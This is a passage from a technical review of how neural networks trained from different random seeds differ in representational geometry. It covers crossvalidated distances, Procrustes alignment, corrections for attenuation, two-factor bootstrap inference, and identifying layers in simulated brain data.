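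Mehrer and colleagues measured this clustering by subtracting the average distance within categories from the average distance between them and dividing by their sum. Clustering increased with dropout over the whole range, but agreement fell again when dropout exceeded 0.6. At a dropout of 0.8, agreement on the centroids had dropped from 0.88 to 0.74, so tighter clusters no longer raised agreement as much.

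Without dropout, layers with stronger clustering agreed less between instances, with a correlation of −0.92. Clustering and disagreement both increase with depth, so this correlation does not show that one causes the other. The dropout experiment, however, suggests that clustering can increase agreement as long as the centroids remain consistent.

### Changes during training

Differences between seeds grew during training and were not simply left over from the random initial weights. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, agreement between instances was high after the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then declined. From about epoch 50 of 350, each instance kept a fairly stable geometry of its own. Agreement and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 across epochs, and from this Mehrer and colleagues concluded that training increases individual differences.

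That conclusion applies to training after the first epoch. Kornblith and colleagues found with CKA that trained networks resemble each other more than untrained ones do. Both results can be true if networks become more similar early in training and less similar later.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how much the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed. These differences changed little in the first 16 training steps. The models then became much more similar until about step 256, as they learned how often each token occurs. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply, although they all kept improving at prediction.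 After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Rare words and content words, such as nouns, differed more between seeds than frequent words and function words.

The late convergence of larger models suggests that the steady decline in the 2020 classifiers is not a general rule, at least for outputs. But agreement in outputs does not determine agreement in RDMs, and another measure of output agreement changes differently over training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) released the models that Fehlauer and colleagues used, with ten seeds at each size. They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

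Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The classifiers' performance was stable across seeds. This is consistent with the 2020 results, because two networks can make the same information available while differing in the distances between individual sentences. Unlike the 2020 design, this experiment does not isolate the effect of initial weights, because the seeds also changed the composition of the training batches.

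### Representations in language models

The closest language-model counterpart to the 2020 experiment is *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small two-layer models on an artificial language with three objectives: predicting the next token, judging grammaticality from labeled examples, and judging grammaticality from rewards. They used ten seeds per objective and correlated RDMs of cosine distances for all 45 pairs of seeds within each objective.

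| Objective | Layer 1: mean correlation | Layer 2: mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Grammaticality, labeled examples | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Grammaticality, rewards | 0.733 | 0.695 |

Yang and colleagues call these geometries reproducible. Squaring the correlations for comparison with the 2020 figures gives about 48% to 60% shared variance, only a little above the 44% that Mehrer and colleagues took to show a substantial difference. Seed variation is therefore similar in size in the two studies, although the two teams describe it differently. The decline with depth does not clearly recur, but two layers are too few to test it.

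Agreement also depends on the training data. For *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained five instances of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on each of five collections of text, then compared their responses to 243 English sentences using linear CKA averaged over the last eight layers.

| Training text | CKA between seeds |
|---|---|
| Simple English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code written as text | 0.86 |
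| C functions | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly code | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

Training increases agreement by more than the raw scores suggest. The untrained networks' score of 0.67 makes the gain from training on Python or assembly code look small, but the equal-distance null model also has a high score for these networks because their patterns spread over many dimensions. Parra's estimates of effective dimensionality imply a null score of 0.51 to 0.59 for the untrained networks, compared with at most 0.33 for those trained on stories and 0.12 for those trained on machine code.

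The machine-code models had only about three effective dimensions, so just a few directions had to match for a high score. The comparison between texts is also limited because the models made 6.8 passes through the Python collection but only 0.35 through the assembly code, and because one of the five seeds used slightly different data preparation.

### Consequences for behavior and brain comparisons

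Networks that differ only in their seed also behave differently. Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, trained as many instances as there were human participants in three tasks, with 36 for recognizing objects, 60 for recognizing digits and 20 for judging the orientation of striped patterns. They correlated the instances' responses image by image. The average correlation between instances ranged from 0.203 to 0.836 depending on the behavioral measure, although their overall accuracy was similar. *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* found that an instance that resembled a particular person on one measure, such as confidence, also tended to resemble that person on others.

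Networks with similar accuracy can also differ for reasons other than the seed. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave networks different training histories and then the same further training. In the 16 of 20 pairs that reached matching accuracy, the two networks still disagreed on 3.06% of individual predictions, and their internal representations remained different. This supports the 2020 finding that equal performance does not imply equal representations.

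It is less clear how seed variation compares with differences between architectures. In *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations*, Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026) tested how much image transformations change the RDMs of 19 models. They attributed 96.5% of the variance to architecture, 2.3% to the choice of transformations and 1.3% to the choice of images. They had studied initial weights and training order in earlier work on small networks. This comparison did not include several seeds per architecture, so the 96.5% is not evidence that seed variation is small.

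Mehrer and colleagues recommend using groups of instances because a good or bad match between one instance and the brain may be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues showed that this risk can be large when they compared each instance with fMRI data from 102 people learning the same artificial language. All ten next-token models matched brain activity significantly somewhere in the brain, and the maps of these matches had an average correlation of about 0.86 between seeds. Of the ten models trained on labeled examples, only four showed a significant match, and their maps correlated at only 0.11 in the first layer and 0.13 in the second. Yet the models trained on labeled examples had more reproducible RDMs than the next-token models, so the geometry that seeds share is evidently not always what matches the brain.

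The risk is much smaller in some other comparisons. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained five seeds for each of several learning rules and compared them with fMRI data. In early visual cortex, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.001 to 0.006, while untrained networks outscored conventionally trained ones by 0.031 in the primary visual cortex. In the inferior temporal cortex, uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger than the variation between seeds, so more images might have resolved that comparison but more seeds would not have.

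Chen and Bonner propose accounting for seed variation in the highest score a model could be expected to reach. If r₁ is the correlation between instances of the model and r₂ the correlation between repeated brain measurements, the limit is √(r₁r₂). With r₁ = 0.64 and r₂ = 0.81, for example, the limit is 0.72, whereas a limit based on the brain data alone would be 0.9. The formula is for matched dimensions of the two representations, so it cannot be applied directly to RDMs. It also suits only claims about an architecture, because it treats differences between seeds as unreliability in the model.

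## Whether two seeds can serve as repeated measurements of one representation

Chen and Bonner treat differences between seeds as noise in the model and call their limit √(r₁r₂) the integrated reliability. If these differences behave like measurement noise, crossvalidation should be able to remove them. An analyst would multiply the pattern differences from one instance by those from another, as fMRI researchers do with two scanning runs, leaving only the geometry common to both. This multiplication fails for ordinary trained networks because unit 7 of one instance has no special relation to unit 7 of the other.

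### Why products between instances vanish

Suppose the cat and the dog differ by (3, 1) in one instance. A second instance has learned the same geometry rotated by 90 degrees, so the difference is (−1, 3). The squared distance is 10 in both instances, and their RDMs agree perfectly. But the dot product of the two differences is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the crossvalidated distance between the cat and the dog is zero.

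In a wide layer, almost any rotation has this effect. If a random rotation relates two instances with P units, the product averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√P of the squared distance, or about 4% for 512 units. Shuffling the units is more misleading. The difference (3, 1) becomes either (3, 1) or (1, 3), so the product is 10 or 6, with an average of 8. In general, the average over all shuffles depends only on how much the two stimuli differ in total activation, so an analyst would get a plausible positive distance that ignores the rest of the pattern.

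Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found almost no correspondence between individual units across seeds. They trained three instances of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, and correlated each of the 512 features in the penultimate layer with the feature of the same number in another instance. The average correlation across test images was 0.003. For features scaled to a variance of 1, this is also the ratio of the average crossvalidated distance between seeds to the average ordinary distance, so crossvalidation would remove 99.7% of the average distance. The geometry was still reproducible across seeds, with a correlation of 0.823 between distances for the same pairs of images and a linear CKA of 0.852.

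The training objective leaves the coordinates of the features arbitrary. The output layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix, so rotating the features and applying the opposite rotation to the weights leaves every output unchanged. This freedom is limited in ResNet-18 because its penultimate features cannot be negative, and most rotations would make some of them negative.

Sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, show a similar contrast between changing coordinates and stable structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many of these features change with the autoencoder's seed, but the subspace that the unstable features span is highly reproducible.

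### A linear network with independent training noise

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analyze a case in which training does act like a noisy measurement. Each input is a random vector with d entries. A fixed "teacher" multiplies the input by a set of weights and adds noise to produce a target. A two-layer linear network learns from n examples to predict the targets. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the added noise.

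If the initial weights are small, the trained first layer has a simple form. It computes a single weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies the result by a vector r of length 1, which has one entry per hidden unit. All activation patterns therefore lie on one line, whose direction r is arbitrary. The input weights that the network learns are the teacher's weights plus an error caused by the noise in the training targets. Two networks trained on independent datasets have independent errors, and if a = n/d is greater than 1, their learned input weights have a correlation of

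SNR / (SNR + 1/(a − 1)).

With an SNR of 4 and two examples per input dimension (a = 2), the correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. It falls to 0.5 at a = 1.25 and rises to 0.94 at a = 5. At a = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy target exactly, the correlation is zero for any finite SNR. The derivation assumes that the two datasets vary along the same principal directions. Umar and Laio's simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, averaged over 50 experiments, matched the theory.

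A correlation of 0.8 means that, averaged over pairs of inputs, 80% of the squared distance in a trained network comes from the shared signal and 20% from training noise. Crossvalidation should recover the 80%, but it can't because the hidden directions r₁ and r₂ differ between the two networks. The product between the networks contains the factor r₁ · r₂, which averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 for random directions among 100 units. If the directions matched, the factor would be 1 and the product would estimate the shared distance without bias, up to an overall scale.

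The RDMs would still agree reasonably well without matching. For normally distributed inputs, the squared distances in the two networks have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64, because each is the square of one weighted sum. Mehrer and colleagues measure agreement by the squared correlation, which here is 41%. Modest noise in the patterns can therefore look like a large disagreement between RDMs.

In this example, both the seed and the training data cause variation. The seed determines only the hidden direction r, which does not affect distances. With more examples than dimensions, the best-fitting input weights are unique, so two seeds trained on the same dataset would learn the same weights, with the same errors, and their RDMs would differ at most in scale. Multiplying their pattern differences would therefore keep the 20% that comes from training noise, even if their hidden directions matched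 perfectly.

The formula therefore doesn't predict how much seeds should differ in experiments such as those of Mehrer and colleagues, whose instances all received the same images. Those instances must differ because a nonlinear network has many solutions with different geometries, a cause that is absent here. Umar and Laio also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 images, some with randomly altered labels. They measured alignment by how well close neighbors in one network predict close neighbors in the other. Alignment decreased as they altered more labels, and it was again lowest near the point where the network could just fit its training set. Both networks in a pair started from the same initial weights, so this experiment also concerns variation in the data.

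### Matching the units first

An obvious fix is to rotate one instance onto another before multiplying. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that brings two sets of patterns as close together as possible. In the two-unit example, it would turn (−1, 3) into (3, 1), giving the correct product of 10. If the second instance lacked the feature in the second coordinate, its aligned difference would be (3, 0), and the product of 9 would include only the feature both instances share.

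The analyst has to estimate the rotation from the stimuli, which can make unrelated representations look similar. In the linear network, all patterns lie on a line, so alignment amounts to choosing a sign. If two such networks have learned unrelated weights and the analyst picks the sign that makes ten stimuli agree best, the resulting correlation can't be negative and averages about 0.25, although the true value is zero. A rotation of 512 units has 130,816 free angles, so it can fit accidental similarities much more closely.

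Pospisil and colleagues show that this overfitting makes networks look too similar, especially when they are unrelated. In their worst-case construction, two unrelated layers with P units and K stimuli have aligned patterns with a cosine of about 0.85√(P/K), which is 0.27 for 512 units and 5,000 images. If the number of units doubles, keeping the error constant requires twice as many images in this worst case and four times as many under their general guarantee. Real layers usually vary along fewer directions than they have units, so the bias should be smaller in practice.

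Fitting the rotation on some stimuli and computing distances from others removes this bias, so the product for unrelated layers averages zero. Held-out alignment still tends to underestimate the shared distances, because a rotation estimated from limited data is slightly wrong and misaligns part of each pattern difference. For example, a rotation that is off by 20 degrees within a plane keeps only 94% of the product.

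Li and Ni used such a split, fitting the rotation on half of the test images and measuring the correlation of individual features on the other half. The rotation raised this correlation from 0.003 to 0.813. The result stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they fitted on 25% to 75% of the images, which suggests that errors in the rotation were small. On CIFAR-10 the correlation rose from 0.005 to 0.902. These correlations imply that most of the variation between patterns would remain after the multiplication, although Li and Ni did not compute crossvalidated distances.

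If the networks are also noisy, passes from different instances have independent noise as long as the instances don't share dropout masks. The similarity measure used by Pospisil and colleagues also needs the covariance within each network, and they point out that two passes per stimulus are enough to remove the noise from it.

Alignment makes patterns comparable without making the geometries more alike. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, using EEG recordings of people imagining movements. A common form of alignment shifts each person's average recording to a shared reference. Before alignment, a classifier could tell which of 19 people a single trial came from 96% of the time, and afterwards it performed at chance. Yet the RDMs changed only by rounding error, because the alignment preserves the distance used to compute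 them, and agreement between people's RDMs stayed at 0.18. Rotations also preserve Euclidean distances, so comparing the instances' own RDMs before and after a rotation can't reveal whether the alignment worked, but products on held-out stimuli can.

### Multiplying whole distance matrices

An alternative is to crossvalidate the RDMs themselves, which does not require matching units across instances because distances between the same stimuli already correspond. The analyst computes an ordinary RDM for each instance and multiplies only RDMs from different instances. If each RDM is its architecture's average RDM plus an independent deviation with mean zero, the deviations average out of these products, which then estimate how large and how similar the average RDMs are.

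The same reasoning gives a correction for attenuation, the tendency of noise to pull correlations toward zero. Suppose that instances from two families of networks have an average RDM correlation of 0.60, while instances within each family correlate at 0.66. The corrected correlation is

0.60 / √(0.66 × 0.66) = 0.91.

These hypothetical numbers suggest that the families have similar average geometries, and that most of the gap between 0.60 and 1 reflects differences that also exist between seeds of one family. Averaging the RDMs within each family makes part of the same correction. With ten instances per family, the Spearman–Brown formula gives each average a reliability of 10 × 0.66/(1 + 9 × 0.66) = 0.95, so the expected correlation between the two averages would be 0.86. When Yang and colleagues compared language models with brain activity, they used averages over ten seeds as well as the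 individual instances.

Dividing by an estimated reliability is risky when the reliability is low. Li and Ni applied the correction to two scores of how difficult each training image is, using two seeds. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 of the 100 image categories, and the largest was about 24,000. They proved that the expected squared error can be infinite even when the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds, because an estimate may fall arbitrarily close to zero. Their alternative corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by upper confidence limits instead of the estimates. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, this more than halved the squared error with 500 units of observation. With 50 units, it made no correction in 87% of runs.

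Reliabilities near 0.66 are much safer, but the significance test can't be applied directly to RDMs because it assumes independent observations, and distances that share a stimulus are not independent.

The correction also requires the errors in the two quantities being compared to be independent. In the CIFAR-100 scores, errors from the same training run had a correlation of 0.28, and Li and Ni avoided this by taking the two scores from different seeds. An analyst comparing two layers of one architecture should likewise take them from different instances. Otherwise, the peculiarities of the shared instance raise the layers' similarity, and dividing by the reliabilities raises it further.

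A corrected score can also rise when networks become less similar, both within and between families. If the correlation between the families fell from 0.60 to 0.57 and the correlation within them fell from 0.66 to 0.60, the corrected value would rise from 0.91 to 0.95. Notaro and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a CKA term to a network's training objective to make people's representations more alike. The agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but its estimated upper limit fell further, so the gap between them shrank.

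### The bias that remains in the average matrix

Even a perfect correction recovers the average RDM over seeds, and this average contains a bias of its own. Let δ be the pattern difference that all instances share (after a suitable rotation) and ηₛ the part specific to seed s, with mean zero over seeds. The squared distance in that instance, before dividing by the number of units, is

|δ + ηₛ|² = |δ|² + 2δ · ηₛ + |ηₛ|².

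Averaging removes the middle term but not the last, which biases the average upward, as measurement noise does in an ordinary distance. Multiplying whole RDMs can't remove this bias, because each RDM already contains the square of its own seed-specific part.

In the first section, adding 20 to every distance raised the cosine between two RDMs from 0.5 to 0.97. If seed-specific variation added that much to every distance, it would similarly raise the cosine between the average RDMs of two families of networks, however many seeds the analyst trained.

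In the linear network, the addition grows with the distance between the two inputs, whether or not their difference affects the teacher's output. If the teacher gives two inputs the same output, their shared distance is zero, but almost every trained network separates them, so their distance in the average RDM is positive. Correctly aligned products between networks trained on independent data would average zero for this pair.

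Correcting for attenuation doesn't help, because the bias is perfectly reproducible and therefore counts as signal. Li and Ni illustrate the general problem with noisy observations of simulated trajectories. They wanted to know whether a movement in one direction tends to continue. Noise in an observed position shifts the steps before and after it in opposite directions, so the trajectory seems to reverse. Dividing by a reliability rescales this error but doesn't remove it. When they multiplied steps from two independent observations of the same trajectory and then corrected for reliability, the average error was 0.0007, compared with 0.44 for a single observation.

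### Instances as a sample of subjects

The most cautious option is to analyze each instance separately. Brain researchers usually crossvalidate within each person and then treat people as a random sample from a population. The equivalent for networks is to estimate each instance's RDM separately, using repeated passes if the network is noisy, compute the comparison score for each instance, and report the average and its uncertainty. This does not require the instances to have matching units or a shared solution.

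In the hypothetical example, the result would be 0.60 instead of 0.91. Both can be correct, since 0.60 measures the similarity of two randomly chosen instances and 0.91 measures the similarity of the average RDMs. The within-family value is 0.66, so changing the family lowers the similarity only slightly more than changing the seed does.

Ten instances in each family give 100 pairs between the families, but the pairs are not independent, because each instance appears in ten of them. Uncertainty therefore has to be estimated by resampling instances, and also stimuli if the claim extends to new ones. Using several instances matters even for summary measures, because these can also vary with the seed. When Notaro and colleagues trained networks on the scalp recordings with three seeds, the estimated upper limit on agreement between people ranged from 0.25 to 0.46 across the seeds.

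A common way to compute such an upper limit, or noise ceiling, is to correlate each RDM with the average of all the others. Averaging reduces individual deviations, so the result is higher than the typical correlation between two individuals. Ten instances with pairwise correlations of 0.66 would have a ceiling of about 0.79. In the brain recordings, the pairwise agreement was 0.18 and the ceiling was 0.42. If all pairs agree equally well, averaging over 18 people would alone produce a ceiling of about 0.38, so most of the gap between 0.18 and 0.42 is weak evidence about individual geometry. Notaro and colleagues rightly decline to interpret the gap as structure specific to each person.

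### Nuisance or real difference?

The appropriate treatment depends on what counts as the true distance. A measured distance d can be split into a shared part, a seed-specific part and noise from the individual pass. Suppose that, for one pair of stimuli, the shared part is 8, seed-specific variation adds 2 on average, and the noise in a single pass adds 3.

| Procedure | Expected distance |
|---|---|
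| One noisy pass, ordinary distance | 13 |
| Crossvalidation between passes of one instance, averaged over seeds | 10 |
| Crossvalidation between instances, units randomly rotated | 0 |
| Crossvalidation between instances, units perfectly matched | 8 |

For a deterministic network, the first two rows would both be 10. The dispute is over whether 10 or 8 is the right target. The seed-specific part is a real and permanent feature of any one instance's geometry, so further measurement would not remove it. Someone who wants to know what an architecture reliably learns might still regard it as a nuisance. Li and Ni define the true value as the average over seeds and note that different seeds may find different solutions. Applied to distances, this definition gives 10, because the average distance includes the average seed-specific variation. Applied to aligned patterns, it gives 8. Treating seeds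 as replicates therefore does not settle which target is right.

Chen and Bonner lean toward the nuisance view. They used simulations of integrated reliability to interpret a model's similarity to the brain. If the similarity is well below the limit set by reliability, the representations must differ in ways that unreliability can't explain. If it reaches the limit, the model may already be right, and only more reliable models and recordings could reveal any remaining flaws. This reasoning assumes that differences between seeds carry no useful information about the question.

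In later work, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined those differences one dimension at a time. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks from different seeds and split each layer's activations into principal components, 36,596 in total. They used regression to predict each component from the activations of each of the other networks, and tested the predictions on held-out images. They defined a component's universality as the median correlation between its predicted and actual values. Most components scored near 0, while a small group scored near 1.

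This result measures something different from the correlation of 0.823 between distances in Li and Ni's networks, so the two need not conflict. Universality counts every component equally, whereas a squared distance gives more weight to components with more variance, which tend to be more universal. The regression could also draw on all layers of the other network, so a component can count as universal even if that network represents it at a different depth. A high universality score therefore doesn't establish that the same layer is reproducible.

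The universal components were also the ones most similar to brain activity. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components, its RDMs matched those of human visual cortex about as well as the full network's did, or slightly better. Treating the seed-specific part as a nuisance therefore loses little when comparing networks with visual cortex. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that, among models that differed in architecture, objective and training data, those with more universal dimensions predicted both monkey brain activity and human judgments more accurately.

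But reproducibility alone does not make a dimension important. Untrained networks also share components, simply because natural images have regular statistics, but those components resemble brain activity much less. Chen and Bonner also caution that many components have intermediate scores and that the remaining differences between networks may be meaningful. Reliability varies from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within one network, so their results fit poorly with a model of a single shared signal plus uniform noise.

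Principal components may separate the two parts better than individual units do. Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, followed ResNet-50 models through training and found that high-variance components were almost fully developed after one pass through the images, while low-variance components took much longer. Individual units showed no such order. The study did not compare seeds, so it remains to be tested whether the components that develop early are also the ones that reproduce across seeds.

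If seed-specific geometry matters for behavior, instances with more different representations should behave more differently. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested this with versions of the language model BERT that differed in their seeds for initial training and fine-tuning. In the first three layers, the rank correlation between representational distance and the difference in performance on a test involving antonyms was 0.21 to 0.26 for Procrustes distance and 0.15 to 0.26 for CKA. Much of the geometric variation may therefore have little effect on that task, or the measures may miss the differences that affect it.

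The choice between 8 and 10 therefore depends partly on the study's purpose. A study of one deployed network should keep its seed-specific geometry, because the network uses that geometry. A study that compares architectures can report how typical instances differ without determining what they share. Only a claim about a common solution requires the shared distance of 8. Estimating that distance requires matching units on separate stimuli, and also independent training sets if chance features of the training data count as error.

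## Identifying layers from noisy data and across seeds

A comparison method should at least recognize the same layer in noisy data or in another instance, whether the analyst wants the geometry that seeds share or the geometry of each instance. Layer identification tests this and, unlike most comparisons of representations, has a known answer. The analyst takes an RDM from a known layer, hides the label and checks whether the method picks the right layer from a list of candidates.

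Kornblith and colleagues used such a test in 2019 to compare similarity measures. They trained networks with the same architecture from different initializations and searched for each layer's closest match in another network, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer almost every time. Measures based on canonical correlation analysis, which is invariant to invertible linear transformations, usually failed. These networks ran without noise. The better measures are also hard to rank when scores are nearly perfect. Adding noise makes the test harder and more like a brain recording.

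### Finding an AlexNet layer in simulated brain data

Schütt and colleagues used AlexNet simulations to test whether RSA could identify the layer that generated the data. In each simulated experiment, they generated data from one layer, using photographs drawn at random from a large collection as stimuli. Each simulated person had voxels at random positions in the layer. Each voxel averaged the nearby activations, with a random weight between 0 and 1 for each feature. (In a convolutional layer, a feature is one filter applied across the whole image.) The simulation turned these responses into a slow fMRI signal and added noise correlated over time and between overlapping voxels.

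The researchers estimated each voxel's response to each photograph in every run, computed crossnobis RDMs and compared them with noise-free RDMs from 12 processing steps of AlexNet. A typical experiment had 100 voxels per person and four runs. Experiments included 5 to 80 people and 10 to 160 photographs. The researchers simulated 100 datasets for each of 3,000 settings, or 300,000 datasets.

A wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in 1.524% of cases, at a significance level of 5% and without correction for testing several layers. When both the people and the photographs changed between experiments, and the researchers used the corrected bootstrap described below, the figure was 0.3%. These percentages count only significant results in favor of a wrong layer, so a test that never found any difference would score 0%. Schütt and colleagues expect more of these errors when other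 layers predict the data nearly as well as the true one.

The low error rates also required the right model of the voxels. Suppose two photographs differ by (1, 1) in two features and another two differ by (1, −1). Both pairs have the same Euclidean distance. A voxel that adds up the features with independent random weights between 0 and 1 has an expected squared difference of 7/6 for the first pair but only 1/6 for the second, because opposite changes largely cancel. In general, the expected squared difference is

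(1/12) × (sum of squared feature differences) + (1/4) × (squared sum of feature differences).

The factors 1/12 and 1/4 are the variance and the squared mean of the weights. Schütt and colleagues therefore combined two parts in a ratio of 1 to 3 to build each candidate RDM, the first treating the features separately and the second summing them. (One passage in the paper reverses this ratio, but the derivation gives 1 to 3.) Analyses that did not account for the averaging over features or positions systematically selected the wrong layer, even with crossvalidated distances.

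An analyst who reads a network's units directly doesn't need a voxel model but can face a similar mismatch. Crossvalidated dropout passes and a noise-free pass can have different true distances, so comparing the two could favor the wrong layer no matter how many passes the analyst runs. The analyst should therefore use the same procedure for the data and the candidates.

All the simulated people shared one trained AlexNet and differed only in which mixtures of units their voxels recorded. The experiment therefore tests robustness to measurement noise and to the sampling of units and photographs, but not to changes in the training seed.

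### Why resampling both factors counts noise three times

To decide whether one layer's score is significantly higher than another's, an analyst needs to know how much the scores would vary if the experiment were repeated. As in the first section, this variance has three parts: S from the choice of subjects, C from the choice of stimuli, and N from measurement noise and the interaction of subjects with stimuli.

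The naive two-factor bootstrap, which resamples subjects and stimuli together, counts the noise variance, N, three times. If a resample contains one person twice and one photograph three times, the noise in that person's response to that photograph counts six times instead of once. Of the five extra counts, one comes from the repeated person, two from the repeated photograph and two from the combination (1 × 2). Over many resamples, these three parts vary by about the same amount and are uncorrelated, so each adds N once. The table shows the result for S = 1, C = 4 and N = 2.

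| Procedure | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole experiment | S + C + N | 7 |
| Resample subjects only | S + N | 3 |
| Resample stimuli only | C + N | 6 |
| Resample both | S + C + 3N | 11 |
| Corrected bootstrap | 2 × (subjects only + stimuli only) − both | 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7 |

The argument about counts is exact for a simple average over people and photographs. An RDM score is more complicated because it depends on pairs of photographs, but the AlexNet simulations support the correction for RDM scores too. With at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli, the corrected estimate was close to the true variability, while the naive estimate was much too large. The corrected estimate can take impossible values because the correction subtracts one noisy estimate from another, so Schütt and colleagues keep it between the larger of the two single-factor estimates and the naive estimate.

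Resampling stimuli can draw the same photograph twice, and the distance between the two copies is zero in every RDM. All models would get credit for predicting these zeros, so the researchers leave them out.

Network studies often have fewer than 20 instances. Bootstrap resampling of n subjects gives, on average, (n − 1)/n of their true variance, or 90% for ten subjects. In simulations with few subjects, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of about 7% when they used the bootstrap variance in a t-test, and up to 12% when they used the bootstrap percentiles directly. Schütt and colleagues recommend an ordinary t-test across subjects when there are fewer than 20 subjects and the stimuli are fixed. The exact version of the two-factor correction also compensates for small samples.

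### More subjects do not replace more stimuli

A t-test across subjects supports conclusions only about the stimuli in the experiment. Schütt and colleagues showed what happens when researchers generalize to other stimuli by simulating two models that predicted the data equally well over a pool of 1,000 stimuli. Each experiment used a random subset of the pool. Tests that accounted only for variation between subjects wrongly declared one model better more often as the number of subjects grew, reaching 60% of experiments with 40 subjects. Tests that also resampled the stimuli had false-positive rates below 1%, so they were cautious and would have missed some real differences.

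Adding subjects makes the error worse because an accidental difference is then measured more precisely. Suppose one model happens to score 0.02 higher on the chosen photographs, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.06 across subjects. With 5 subjects, the standard error is 0.027, so the difference looks like chance. With 40 subjects, the standard error is 0.009 and the difference becomes significant, although it would disappear with new photographs.

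The same reasoning applies when network instances replace subjects. If the photographs stay the same, training 40 seeds instead of 10 would not help show that one layer generally resembles another more closely. It would make a false conclusion about new photographs more likely unless the test also accounts for the choice of stimuli.

### Sensitivity to differences between layers

A useful method must detect real differences between layers as well as avoid false conclusions. In the AlexNet simulations, using more photographs, subjects or runs made the layers easier to tell apart. Extra runs helped most, probably because they reduce both the noise and the variance penalty of crossvalidation. Extra photographs helped slightly more than extra subjects because the choice of photographs caused more of the variation in these simulations. Extra runs are easier to obtain from a network with activation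 noise, because another pass takes far fewer resources than another scanning run.

In the paper's appendices, the whitened cosine did best in a comparison of RDM measures with 10 subjects, 40 photographs and only two runs. All the measures were more sensitive when the photographs stayed the same between experiments.

The ranking was less consistent in real recordings. Schütt and colleagues took subsets of calcium-imaging data from individual neurons in six mouse visual areas and tried to identify which area each subset came from. Whitened measures did better on average, but unwhitened measures did slightly better for some areas. This is a small exception to Diedrichsen and colleagues' earlier conclusion that RDM whitening never makes inference worse. Dividing each neuron's response by its own noise level, a simple form of unit whitening, clearly improved sensitivity. Accounting for correlated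 noise between neurons as well improved it only a little more.

### Matching layers across ten seeds

*The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) tested whether layers could be identified across seeds, using ten instances of All-CNN-C. This architecture had shown the strongest decline in agreement between seeds in experiments by Mehrer and colleagues. Each instance processed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The paper gives the number of layers as nine in its methods and ten in a figure caption, so chance accuracy is about 11% or 10%.

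The researchers wanted to know which distances in an RDM carry the information that identifies a layer. They suspected that differences among very small distances mostly reflect noise and that differences among very large ones vary between individuals. To remove both kinds of difference, they ranked the distances in each RDM and applied two thresholds. Distances below the lower threshold become 0, those above the upper threshold become 1, and those in between rise linearly from 0 to 1.

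With thresholds at the 40th and 65th percentiles, for example, a distance at the 30th percentile becomes 0, one at the 50th becomes 0.4 and one at the 70th becomes 1. Only about 473 of the 1,891 distances between the 62 images fall between these thresholds and keep a graded value. The matrix retains most of the geometry when the thresholds are far apart, but as they get closer it mainly shows which images are neighbors, which Lin and Kriegeskorte call the topology of the representation.

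To identify layers, they held out one instance and averaged the transformed matrices of the other nine for each layer. They then assigned each held-out matrix to the layer with the nearest average. They repeated this for every instance and with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise added to the distances.

When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, matrices that kept most of the geometry identified layers better than those that mainly kept the topology. With less noise, the two did not differ significantly. Matrices that recorded only the very closest neighbors could be significantly worse. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that an RDM contains more information than needed to identify a layer when noise is low, but the extra detail helps when noise is high. They do not recommend replacing distances with topology in general.

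A parallel test used fMRI recordings of 24 people to identify eight brain regions from responses to the same 62 images. Again, the geometry-sensitive and topology-sensitive matrices did not differ significantly (p = 0.434). However, the significance tests resampled subjects or instances together with images, apparently without the correction for triple-counted noise. They may therefore have missed real differences, so the results are only weak evidence that the two kinds of matrix work equally well.

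Lin and Kriegeskorte also mapped the layers, and the transformed matrices separated them more smoothly than the original RDMs did. Their maps used the thresholds that had identified layers best in the same data, which favors the transformed matrices. The smoother separation did not come with higher accuracy.

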